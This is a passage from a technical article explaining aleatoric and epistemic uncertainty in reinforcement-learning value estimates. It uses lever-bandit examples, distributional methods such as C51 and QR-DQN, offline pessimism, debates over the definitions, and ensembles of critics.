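# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in learned value functions, and pessimism in high-noise states

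## Background: values, returns and two reasons to be unsure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents do this by estimating values, which are the average amounts of reward they can expect to collect from a given situation onward. These estimates can be uncertain for two reasons. The environment may be random, so that the same action in the same situation brings a high reward one time and a low reward the next. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The agent may also have seen too little of the environment to tell what the average is, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The two call for different behaviour, and an algorithm that confuses them can make errors that further training does not fix.

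### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

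An agent's return from a state is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects by following its policy from there, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Two runs from the same state can produce quite different returns, and the value of the state is the average return over all possible runs. Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-function Q(s, a) as the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with the exact Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest Q in every state.

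In the notation of *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), Q is the mean of the return distribution, which is the probability distribution of the return from a given state and action. Two actions can therefore have the same Q even if one always gives the same return and the other's return varies widely.

The agent has to learn Q from experience. It could wait for each run to finish and record the whole return, but most methods instead update toward the temporal-difference target, which is the reward just observed plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value. Suppose an agent estimates the value of some action at 7. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best action it currently estimates at 8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 1.2 above the old estimate. The agent then moves its estimate a small fraction of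 the way toward the target, say a tenth, to 7.12. Repeated over many steps, these updates carry information about distant rewards back to the states that lead to them. The target combines an observed reward, which could have been different by chance, with an estimate that may be wrong.

### Noise and ignorance

The standard definitions come from general machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary settles the second question, but even the best possible model of the coin yields only probabilities. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, one forecaster is very certain that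 the chance of rain is 50%, while another puts it at 20% with little confidence because there is little data. The first forecaster faces randomness but has hardly any ignorance, while the second has plenty of ignorance about weather that is fairly predictable.

For a learned value, aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the spread in returns that remains however much data the agent has. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) traces it to random rewards, random or incompletely observed states, and random actions by the agent. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is uncertainty about the value, which is the average return, and more data would reduce it. A high-noise state is one from which returns vary widely, whatever their average.

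### A safe lever and a noisy lever

The smallest setting in which this matters is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. It has one state and a few levers, and each pull gives one reward and ends the episode. The return is therefore that single reward, and a lever's value is its average reward.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 4. The noisy lever gives either 0 or 10 with equal chance, so its value, or average reward, is 5. Both outcomes are 5 away from that average, so the standard deviation is also 5. If the agent wants the most reward in the long run, the noisy lever is better, because it gives 1 more per pull on average.

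The agent does not start with these facts, so it has to estimate the noisy lever's value by averaging the payouts it has seen. The typical error of this average is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the payouts divided by the square root of the number of independent pulls, or 5/√n here. The standard error is 2.5 after four pulls and 0.5 after a hundred, but the standard deviation of the payouts stays at 5.

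| Pulls of the noisy lever | Standard error of its estimated value | Standard deviation of its payouts | Chance that its observed average is below 4 | Chance that the next pull pays less than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 31% | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 2% | 50% |

The fourth column gives the chance that an agent relying on the plain average would rank the levers wrongly, and this chance falls toward zero. The last column gives the chance that the better lever disappoints on any particular pull. This chance stays at one half, but it gives an agent that cares about averages no reason to choose differently.

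Noise and ignorance are still linked, because the standard error is proportional to the standard deviation. The agent needs more pulls to learn a noisier lever's value equally well. To reach a standard error of 0.5, it needs 400 pulls if the lever's standard deviation is 10, compared with 100 if it is 5. Early in training, a high-noise state is therefore often a poorly known one, which makes the two quantities easy to confuse.

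### Two distributions over the same numbers

Each kind of uncertainty corresponds to a probability distribution over amounts of reward. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) presents both. The first is the density of returns given a state, which captures noise. The second is the posterior over the mean return, which captures the agent's ignorance by assigning probabilities to what the value might be, given the data so far.

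For the noisy lever, the return distribution consists of two spikes of equal height, at 0 and at 10. The posterior over the value has a single peak that, with enough data, lies close to 5, even though the lever never produces a payout of 5.

The posterior can be calculated exactly here. Suppose the agent knows that the lever pays 0 or 10 but not the probability p of a 10, so that the value is 10p, and it starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Murphy gives the update rule for levers with two outcomes. The agent's belief about p is a beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, one for each outcome, that go up by one whenever that outcome occurs. The standard deviation of the posterior over the value is 2.9 before any pulls, 1.9 after four pulls with two 10s, and 0.49 after a hundred pulls with fifty 10s. The last figure is almost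 the same as the standard error in the table, while the early figures are lower than the standard error because the starting assumption confines the value to the range from 0 to 10. Schmitt and colleagues cite a general theorem behind this agreement, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which a posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n if suitable regularity conditions hold. They add that reinforcement learning with neural networks does not satisfy all of those conditions.

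The same construction extends to environments with many states. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) describe how to draw one sample from the distribution over values by picking an environment that the data leave plausible, finding the distribution of returns in it, and taking the average. Averaging removes the noise in the returns, so the samples vary only with the choice of environment, and this variation vanishes as the data single out the true environment.

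The terminology has made the two kinds of uncertainty easier to confuse. Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of methods that learn the whole distribution of returns, which was originally called the "value distribution". An appendix to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* argues that the later name, "return distribution", is technically more correct, because these methods learn the noise in returns, while a distribution over values would describe ignorance of the true value.

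### What an agent needs each quantity for

Ignorance matters first for exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them. An agent whose first two pulls of the noisy lever both give 0, which happens one time in four, will estimate its value at 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will never pull that lever again. A common remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, which favors little-tried actions until the agent has learned more about them. The bonus has to measure ignorance because, as Schmitt and colleagues point out, an agent that based it on the spread of returns would keep choosing the action with the noisiest return.

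Suppose the noisy lever instead pays 0 or 6, so that its value and standard deviation are both 3 and the safe lever, worth 4, is now better. With a bonus of one standard deviation of the payouts, the noisy lever scores 3 + 3 = 6 against 4, and the agent pulls it forever, losing an average of 1 per pull. With a bonus of one standard error, the noisy lever scores 3 + 3/√n, which drops below 4 after about ten pulls if the observed average is close to 3. Lockwood and Si similarly point out that an agent learns nothing by returning to a region of an environment where all the uncertainty is noise.

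Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for Thompson sampling, an exploration method in which the agent draws one plausible value for each action from its posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. Their agent has full information about two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the second gives a fixed reward just under 1. Used correctly, Thompson sampling picks the second action every time, because the agent has no ignorance left to sample from. If the agent draws from the return distribution instead, half of its draws for the first action are 1 and beat the fixed reward, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the original two-lever example, the same mistake would make the agent choose the noisy lever too rarely. Half of the draws for that lever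 are 0, so even a fully informed agent would pull the safe lever half the time and give up 0.5 per choice on average.

Estimates of noise are also useful for setting an agent's attitude to risk. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average return counts. Some tasks call for risk aversion, a preference for less variable returns even if the average is lower. Luis and colleagues name medical treatment as a case in which accounting for noise is key. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent needs the return distribution, not the posterior over the value. Someone who can pull just one lever, once, and needs at least 4 has good reason to choose the safe lever, even after a million observations of the other. Osband and colleagues find it "not entirely clear" what an agent that only maximises average reward gains from modelling the return distribution,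 although agents that did so had scored well on Atari games.

The third use is caution when data are scarce, and its importance depends on how the agent gets its data. In online learning, the agent tends to correct an overestimate because it tries the overrated action and learns from the result. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as a log of another system's decisions, and can't collect more. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, say the main difficulty offline is that the new policy may favour actions the dataset hardly covers, where the estimated values are unreliable and the agent can't discover the error through interaction. They therefore want the agent to seek out epistemic uncertainty when it explores online and avoid it when it learns offline.

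Fixed datasets also expose a gap in the definition of ignorance as whatever more data would reduce, because the definition doesn't specify which data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two locations. At the first, every label is a fair coin flip. At the second, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. A million examples from the first location leave a learner exactly as unsure about the second as it was at the start, but a single example from the second removes all doubt. Likewise, lengthening a log that contains only pulls of the safe lever reveals nothing about the noisy one. In Young's analysis, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse of the share of samples that come from the informative location. If one record in a thousand is a pull of the noisy lever, it takes about 100,000 records to bring the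 standard error down to 0.5.

Offline methods often address this difficulty with pessimism, ranking actions by estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty. Whether this is sensible for the noisy lever depends on what the penalty measures. If it is based on the standard error, it shrinks as pulls of the lever accumulate, and the agent eventually makes the better choice. A penalty based on the spread of the payouts does not shrink with more data, so the agent may avoid the lever permanently and get 4 when it could average 5.

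## The return distribution, and what counts as noise

To treat noise and ignorance differently, an agent needs an estimate of each. The usual estimate of noise is the spread of the return distribution learned by a distributional method. The fit can be very good with plenty of data, but some of the spread may come from the learning process or from facts about the environment that the agent can't observe. It is debatable whether either should count as noise.

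### From average returns to whole distributions

Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its average reward plus γ times the average value of the state and action that come next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, drop the averages and work with the random return itself, which they write as Z:

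Z(s, a) =ᴅ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴅ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness comes from the reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and the return from there onward.

A companion article, *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning* (Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017), illustrates the distributional Bellman equation with a commuter whose train journey has three five-minute legs. One day in five the train breaks down, which adds 15 minutes. The journey takes 18 minutes on average, but any actual journey takes either 15 or 30. The ordinary Bellman equation gives the average remaining time, which is 18 minutes at the first station and 13 at the second. The distributional version keeps the outcomes separate, with 15 or 30 minutes at the first station and 10 or 25 at the second.

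For a fixed policy, an agent can start from any guess at the return distributions and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the current guess. Bellemare and colleagues prove that each replacement multiplies the distance to the true distributions by at most γ. They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the area between two cumulative probability curves.

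This guarantee fails when the agent is also improving its policy. The averages still converge, but the distributions may not, because a return distribution depends on the policy and a tiny change in estimated values can switch the policy. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a safe lever, worth 4, and a noisy lever that pays 0 or 8.02 with equal probability, for an average of 4.01. The best policy pulls the noisy lever, so the return from the corridor has a standard deviation of about 4. If the agent underestimates the noisy lever by 0.02, it plans to pull the safe one, and its noise estimate for the corridor drops to zero. Bellemare and colleagues use a similar two-state example to show this instability.

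### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each method uses a simplified form. Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm uses 51 evenly spaced returns, called atoms, and learns a probability for each. In their Atari experiments, the atoms run from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart.

To build a training target, the algorithm takes the next state's distribution for the action with the highest average, multiplies each atom by γ and adds the observed reward. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an atom at 8 moves to 8.2. This is halfway between the neighbouring atoms at 8.0 and 8.4, so the algorithm splits the probability equally between them. It then trains the network to match the resulting probabilities, using the standard classification loss. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018)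 later proved that sample-based methods of this type converge.

Dividing the probability preserves the average, 8.2, but adds variance. If the shifted atoms land evenly across the gaps, each update adds an average of 0.4²/6, or about 0.027. Each update also multiplies the existing variance by γ², so over a long chain of states the artificial variance builds up to 0.027/(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.99 that is about 1.3, a standard deviation of nearly 1.2, even if nothing in the environment is random. Bellemare and colleagues found that many of the distributions learned on Atari games looked close to bell curves, even though the emulator is deterministic, and they attributed this to the rounding onto fixed atoms.

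### QR-DQN and the quantile loss

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduces QR-DQN, which reverses the representation by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. The algorithm stores N returns, each with probability 1/N, and trains them to be quantiles at evenly spaced fractions. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of a distribution lies. With N = 4, the fractions are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. Because the returns are learned, the designer doesn't have to specify their range in advance.

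The training rule is the quantile loss. For a fraction τ, an estimate θ and an observed return z, the loss is τ(z − θ) if the return is above the estimate and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if it is below. When τ is high, an estimate that is too low costs more than one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate toward the top of the distribution. (Dabney and colleagues reverse the two weights when they describe them in words, but their formula is correct and matches the account in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019).)

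On the noisy lever, which pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, the average loss of an estimate θ between 0 and 10 is

½τ(10 − θ) + ½(1 − τ)θ = 5τ + (½ − τ)θ.

This is a straight line in θ, so the best estimate lies at one end unless τ is exactly one half.

| Fraction τ | Average loss at θ = 0 | Average loss at θ = 5 | Average loss at θ = 10 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 4.375 | 0 |
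| 37.5% | 1.875 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | anything from 0 to 10 |
| 62.5% | 3.125 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 4.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 10 |

Four quantiles therefore settle at 0, 0, 10 and 10. Their average and standard deviation are both 5, which is exactly right. Five quantiles would include the 50% quantile, which has no unique best position, so their average could be anything from 4 to 6. Dabney and colleagues point out this lack of uniqueness for distributions with jumps. It matters little in their Atari agent, which has 200 quantiles, because misplacing one by 10 would move the average by only 0.05.

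The agent can learn the quantiles one payout at a time. It moves θ up by ατ when the payout is above θ and down by α(1 − τ) when the payout is below, where α is a small step size, regardless of how far θ is from the payout. For the 87.5% quantile, a payout of 10 raises the estimate by 0.875α and a payout of 0 lowers it by 0.125α, so it rises by 0.375α per pull on average until it reaches 10. For the 50% quantile, the two steps are equal, so the estimate moves up and down at random. In an environment with many states, the agent uses the next state's quantiles instead of observed returns. It multiplies each of them by γ, adds the reward, and updates every quantile of the current state against each result.

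Dabney and colleagues checked the method in a small two-room grid where one move in ten went in a random direction. They compared the learned distribution at the starting square with the returns from 1,000 simulated runs, and the Wasserstein distance between the two shrank over 10,000 training episodes. On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN's median score was 211% of a human baseline. C51 reached 178%, and DQN, the agent that both methods modify and that learns only the average return, reached 79%.

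Both distributional agents still pick the action with the highest average return, so a different treatment of risk can't explain these scores. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that learning a distribution helps an approximate learner train, because a distribution may be a more stable target than an average and its many probabilities give the network more to predict. These benefits would help the network learn values, but they would not show that the distribution's spread measures noise accurately.

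### The learned spread when data are scarce

Once there is enough data on an action and the policy has stopped changing, the spread of the learned quantiles approaches the noise in that action's returns, as closely as the representation allows. With little data, the spread can be too wide or too narrow.

After one pull of the noisy lever, the best fit puts every quantile at the single observed payout, so the estimated noise is zero, the same estimate the safe lever would give. The true variance is 25, but after n pulls the variance of the observed payouts averages 25(1 − 1/n), which is 12.5 after two pulls and 18.75 after four.

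Neural networks can also overestimate noise, because they predict quantiles even for actions that the data hardly cover. Suppose an action always returns 4, but its four predicted quantiles have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The variance among the quantiles will average 3. An agent that treats this variance as noise will estimate the noise's standard deviation at about 1.7, although all of that spread is epistemic. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of noise, and they correct the bias by splitting the variance across several networks.

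Engineers have the same problem with wind loads on buildings. Li and colleagues observe in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* that wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so their model of the randomness also has epistemic uncertainty. This is a problem for an offline agent because its noise estimates are least reliable for actions that its data covers poorly, where it most needs caution.

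### Noisy targets in a deterministic environment

More data on an action would fix scarcity. A different problem is that the agent partly generates its own training targets. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) shows that these targets vary even if the environment is deterministic.

They begin with the standard model of a measurement, in which an observation equals a true quantity plus noise. The true quantity here is Q*(s, a), the value of the action under the best policy. The observation is the temporal-difference target r + γQπ(s′, a′), where π is the agent's current policy. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the noise term

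ε = (r − E[r]) + γ(Qπ(s′, a′) − E[max Q*(s′, ·)]),

where E is an average over the environment's randomness and the maximum is over actions in the next state. In a deterministic environment the reward always equals its average, so the first bracket is zero. Only one next state is possible, so the second average has nothing to average over. What remains is γ times the gap between the current value of the next state and its best possible value, and this gap changes whenever the policy changes. It also differs from one state and action to another.

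For example, suppose an action always earns 1 and leads to a state whose best value is 8. With γ = 0.9, the action's true value is 8.2. If the agent's estimate of that state's value rises over training from 0 to 4, 6, 7.5 and 8, the targets are 1, 4.6, 6.4, 7.75 and 8.2. Their standard deviation is 2.6, although every run under the best policy gives the same return.

Nikolov and colleagues treat this variation as noise, which makes sense for deciding how much to trust a target. But it doesn't fit the definition of noise, because it disappears once the policy and the next-state estimates settle. It also doesn't average out, as people usually expect measurement noise to do. No policy is worth more than the best one, so if Qπ is the exact value of the current policy, the leftover term in a deterministic environment is never positive. The five targets above average 5.6, far below 8.2. An agent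 that labels their spread as noise attributes to the environment an error that it could correct.

An agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate will sometimes make a serious mistake by acting at random, and this spreads out its returns. Gendron-Bellemare and colleagues found that their agent, when playing the game Space Invaders, learned to predict the chance that it would make such a mistake and lose. More data doesn't remove this spread, but the designer can remove it by turning off exploration.

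### What a better sensor would reveal

Some apparent noise comes from what the agent can't see. In Pong, exactly when the score changes depends on internal console registers that do not appear on the screen. Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's predicted distribution had two peaks over five consecutive frames, one for each possible timing. Access to the registers would let an agent predict the timing exactly, but playing more games with only the screen would not remove the uncertainty.

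The same is true of a coin toss, the standard example of randomness. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the tossed coin could predict its face better than chance. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is therefore clear only within a given model.

Suppose the noisy lever has a lamp behind its panel that lights up whenever the next payout will be 10. For an agent that can't see the lamp, the lever has a value of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and more pulls can't reduce that noise. If the designer adds a camera that shows the lamp, the single high-noise state becomes two states without any noise, one worth 10 and one worth 0. The agent can now pull the noisy lever when the lamp is on and the safe lever when it is off, for an average of 7 per pull,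 which is 2 more than it could get without the camera.

What counts as noise depends on the type of model as well as the sensor. For example, two lamps might each be lit half the time, independently, with a payout of 10 whenever exactly one is lit. A linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each lit lamp, can do no better than predict 5 every time, so its errors keep a standard deviation of 5 however long it trains. A model that can represent combinations of lamps can learn to predict every payout exactly from the same data.

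*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) distinguishes approximation uncertainty from model uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between the learned model and the best model of its type, which tends to shrink with more data. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between that best model and the best predictor of any type. The linear model's error on the two lamps comes entirely from this second gap, which more data does not reduce.

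Researchers disagree about whether to count this error as noise or ignorance. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes the choice. If "irreducible" means irreducible for the given type of model, the error counts as noise. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest that switching to a stronger model is also a way of reducing uncertainty, and on that view the error counts as ignorance. The choice affects both estimates because many methods compute ignorance by subtracting noise from total uncertainty.

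### Ignorance as avoidable error

The excess risk of a prediction is its average squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* applies this definition to Q-values, treating the best predictor's error as aleatoric uncertainty and the excess as epistemic uncertainty.

If an agent estimates the noisy lever's value at 7, its squared error is 49 when the lever gives 0 and 9 when it gives 10, for an average of 29. The best constant prediction, 5, has an average squared error of 25. The extra 4 is the squared distance between 7 and 5. In general, the average squared error equals the variance of the target plus the squared distance between the estimate and the target's true average.

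Excess risk can detect errors that ensemble disagreement misses. If ten networks all estimate the lever at 7, their disagreement is zero, but each has an excess risk of 4. But the agent can't calculate the excess directly, because it doesn't know the true average.

Excess risk also measures something slightly different from doubt. An agent whose first two pulls pay 0 and 10 will estimate the value at exactly 5, so its excess risk is zero by luck, but its standard error is still 3.5. Averaged over all the samples of n pulls the agent might have drawn, excess risk is 25/n, which is the square of the standard error.

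Temporal-difference learning complicates the definition further, because the target contains the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. In the deterministic example above, if the agent values the next state at 4, the target is 4.6. An estimate of 4.6 then has no excess risk relative to that target, although the true value is 8.2. The definition therefore measures ignorance of the current target, which equals ignorance of the true value only if the next state's estimate is right. Similarly, the target's variance includes one step's randomness but omits most of the later noise.

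### Is the distinction a modelling choice?

Engineers who assess structural safety reached a related conclusion years before deep reinforcement learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who consider the distinction useful in practice, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such way. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further, calling the distinction a decision about where to stop refining and "not a property of the world".

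*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that researchers use each term for several different things. They use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited data, and a formula that estimates this last quantity, all of which can differ. They use "epistemic" for both uncertainty about a model's parameters and the amount by which more data would sharpen its predictions.

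The formula they examine most closely uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. It treats the entropy of the model's overall prediction as the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the predictions from each plausible parameter setting as the aleatoric part. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the epistemic part.

An agent faces a lever that pays 0 or 10 with unknown chances. If it considers every probability equally likely, it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next payout, of which the formula assigns 0.72 bits to noise and 0.28 to ignorance. If the lever pays 10 half the time, the next payout will still carry 1 bit of uncertainty after unlimited pulls, so none of the original bit was reducible. If the lever always pays 10, the whole bit was reducible. The 0.28 is correct as an average over all the levers the agent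 thinks possible, but it is far off for both of these. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations with models simple enough to solve exactly, and likewise found that the formula could be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction with little data, though the error faded as data accumulated.

Even so, the epistemic part of the formula works well for choosing which data to collect. In their experiments, it beat total entropy at this, even though it tended to be the worse estimate of the long-run reduction. Their explanation is that it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, a short-run quantity that matters when choosing data a few points at a time.

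They propose to start from a decision and a loss function instead. Uncertainty is then the loss an agent expects when it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. This is a variance for squared error and an entropy for the usual loss on probabilistic predictions. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss after unlimited further data. It depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the agent collects data.

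A suitable agent estimating the noisy lever's value can eventually remove all of its uncertainty by pulling the lever. If it is predicting the next payout instead, a variance of 25 will remain. If it can only read a log of the safe lever, it can reduce neither its uncertainty about the noisy lever's value nor that variance. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

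Young proves that two of the usual definitions of ignorance can conflict, so no classification of uncertainty can always satisfy both. One defines ignorance by the entropy formula above, and the other defines it as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. In a noiseless version of the two-location example, all of the uncertainty about the second location is ignorance by the formula, but data from the first location never reduce it.

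People who want to keep the distinction can accept much of this, because a quantity that depends on a framework can still be well defined once the framework is fixed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible "within the chosen modelling framework". It adds that some randomness, such as radioactive decay, is a matter of physical law, so no richer model would remove it. For a particular agent, the designer has already chosen the sensors, the network and the source of data, so whether the agent's uncertainty about a lever shrinks with more pulls is a question of fact. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty in this way, so part of the dispute is about whether the old names do more harm than good.

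A second reply draws on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probability is subjective. Suppose an agent regards a series of pulls as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The theorem implies that its beliefs must have the same form as if the lever had a fixed but unknown chance of paying 10, together with a degree of belief in each possible chance. The fixed chance represents noise and the beliefs about it represent ignorance, without assuming that the lever is physically random. *It's all in your head* (2026) uses the theorem for a different purpose, to argue that epistemic probability can describe both kinds of uncertainty, but the theorem still separates the two. In the deterministic example, training targets are not exchangeable while the policy is improving, because later ones are systematically closer to the truth, so the theorem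 gives no support for treating their spread as noise.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that labelling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic may be irrelevant to an agent that simply has to choose now. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, treats this as something to test, by checking whether the conclusions of a risk analysis change when the analysts recategorise its uncertainties. The label makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent that ranks levers by their estimated averages. It matters once the agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, because only a penalty for ignorance should shrink as the agent gathers data.

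## Ensembles of value functions: measuring ignorance

A distributional method estimates noise. To estimate ignorance, an agent would ideally compute the posterior over each value, but nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network. Instead, the agent usually trains an ensemble of critics, which are networks that predict values, and treats their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Whether this works depends on what makes the critics disagree. On the noisy lever, their disagreement can follow the standard error, vanish after one pull, or never vanish, depending on how they are trained.

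### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapts the bootstrap to neural networks. The bootstrap is a statistical technique for gauging the error of an estimate without new data. A statistician with n records draws n of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Recomputing the estimate on many datasets drawn this way gives a spread of estimates, which approximates how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

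Bootstrapped DQN keeps the lower layers of the DQN agent, which process the screen, but splits the network above them into several "heads" that each predict their own Q-values. A random mask determines which heads train on which experience. Each head computes its temporal-difference targets from an earlier copy of itself. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the episode ends. This imitates Thompson sampling, using the heads in place of samples from the posterior.

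Following one head for a whole episode lets the agent carry out a plan whose reward comes only after many steps. Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of states with a large reward at the far end. Agents with the same network failed on long chains if they switched heads at every step or let the heads vote. On 49 Atari games, a version with ten heads reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, using less than 20% more computing time.

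An agent that needs a bonus or a penalty can instead calculate the mean and variance of the heads' predictions, as Nikolov and colleagues do. These estimates are rough when there are few critics. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 40% with four critics, 24% with ten and 9% with 64.

### Critics trained on resampled data

The noisy lever gives a reward of 0 or 10, and a critic trained on a resampled log predicts the average reward in that resampled log. If the rewards in the original log have variance v, the average of n random draws from it has variance v/n. For a long log, v is close to 25, so the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of about 5/√n, which is the standard error of the average. Their disagreement grows with noise and shrinks with data, as a measure of ignorance about an average should.

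With masks, the variance among the heads depends on the probability p that a head trains on a given record. For a long log, this variance is about (1 − p)/p times v/n, which matches the squared standard error at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, the heads' standard deviation is a third of the standard error, and at p = 1 resampling adds no variance.

Osband and colleagues were surprised that p made little difference on Atari. They settled on p = 1, so all ten heads trained on the same data, yet the heads still learned distinct policies. But in a small regression test with noisy data, resampling had been essential for useful uncertainty estimates. One of their explanations is that Atari is deterministic, so its outcomes contain no noise to resample.

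Resampling also fails when the data happen not to vary. Two pulls of the noisy lever give the same payout half the time. Every resampled log is then identical, so all critics produce the same estimate, although the true standard error is 3.5. Similarly, the critics of an agent that has never received a reward may all predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy in which each critic's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. The trainable network learns to offset the fixed one where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, the critics' predictions still differ because their fixed networks differ. An ensemble with these fixed networks was the only agent tested that achieved a positive return on a task in which a cart must swing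 a pole upright and moving the cart incurs a small penalty.

The paper also proves an exact result for linear models with bell-curve noise. If each critic trains on a copy of the data with extra noise added, and its estimate is pulled toward its own random draw from the prior, the critics are exact draws from the posterior. For a single lever whose payouts have a standard deviation of 5, and a prior that is equally wide, each critic adds fresh noise to the n payouts and averages them with its prior draw. These n + 1 numbers each have a variance of 25, so the critics' standard deviation is 5/√(n + 1). This is 5 before the first pull, 2.2 after four pulls and 0.5 after a hundred.

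The added noise has to be as large as the lever's own noise, which the agent usually doesn't know. Resampling captures the noise in each state from the data, so the deep version goes back to masks with p = 0.5.

### Critics that differ only in their initial weights

Many ensembles omit resampling altogether. All critics then train on the same data with the same loss, and only their random initial weights differ. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyse such ensembles in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where training has an exact formula. After a critic has trained on a set of state-action pairs X with targets Y, its prediction for another pair u is

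Q(u) = Q₀(u) + c·(Y − Q₀(X)) = c·Y + [Q₀(u) − c·Q₀(X)].

Here Q₀ is the function the critic computed before training, and c is a list of coefficients that reflect how similar u is to each pair in the data. If the targets are observed rewards, c·Y is the same for every critic, so all of their disagreement comes from the bracket, which contains no rewards. With temporal-difference targets, the formula has more terms that trace the policy through the data, but the rewards still affect only the critics' average. Reward noise therefore shifts all the critics together without adding to their spread.

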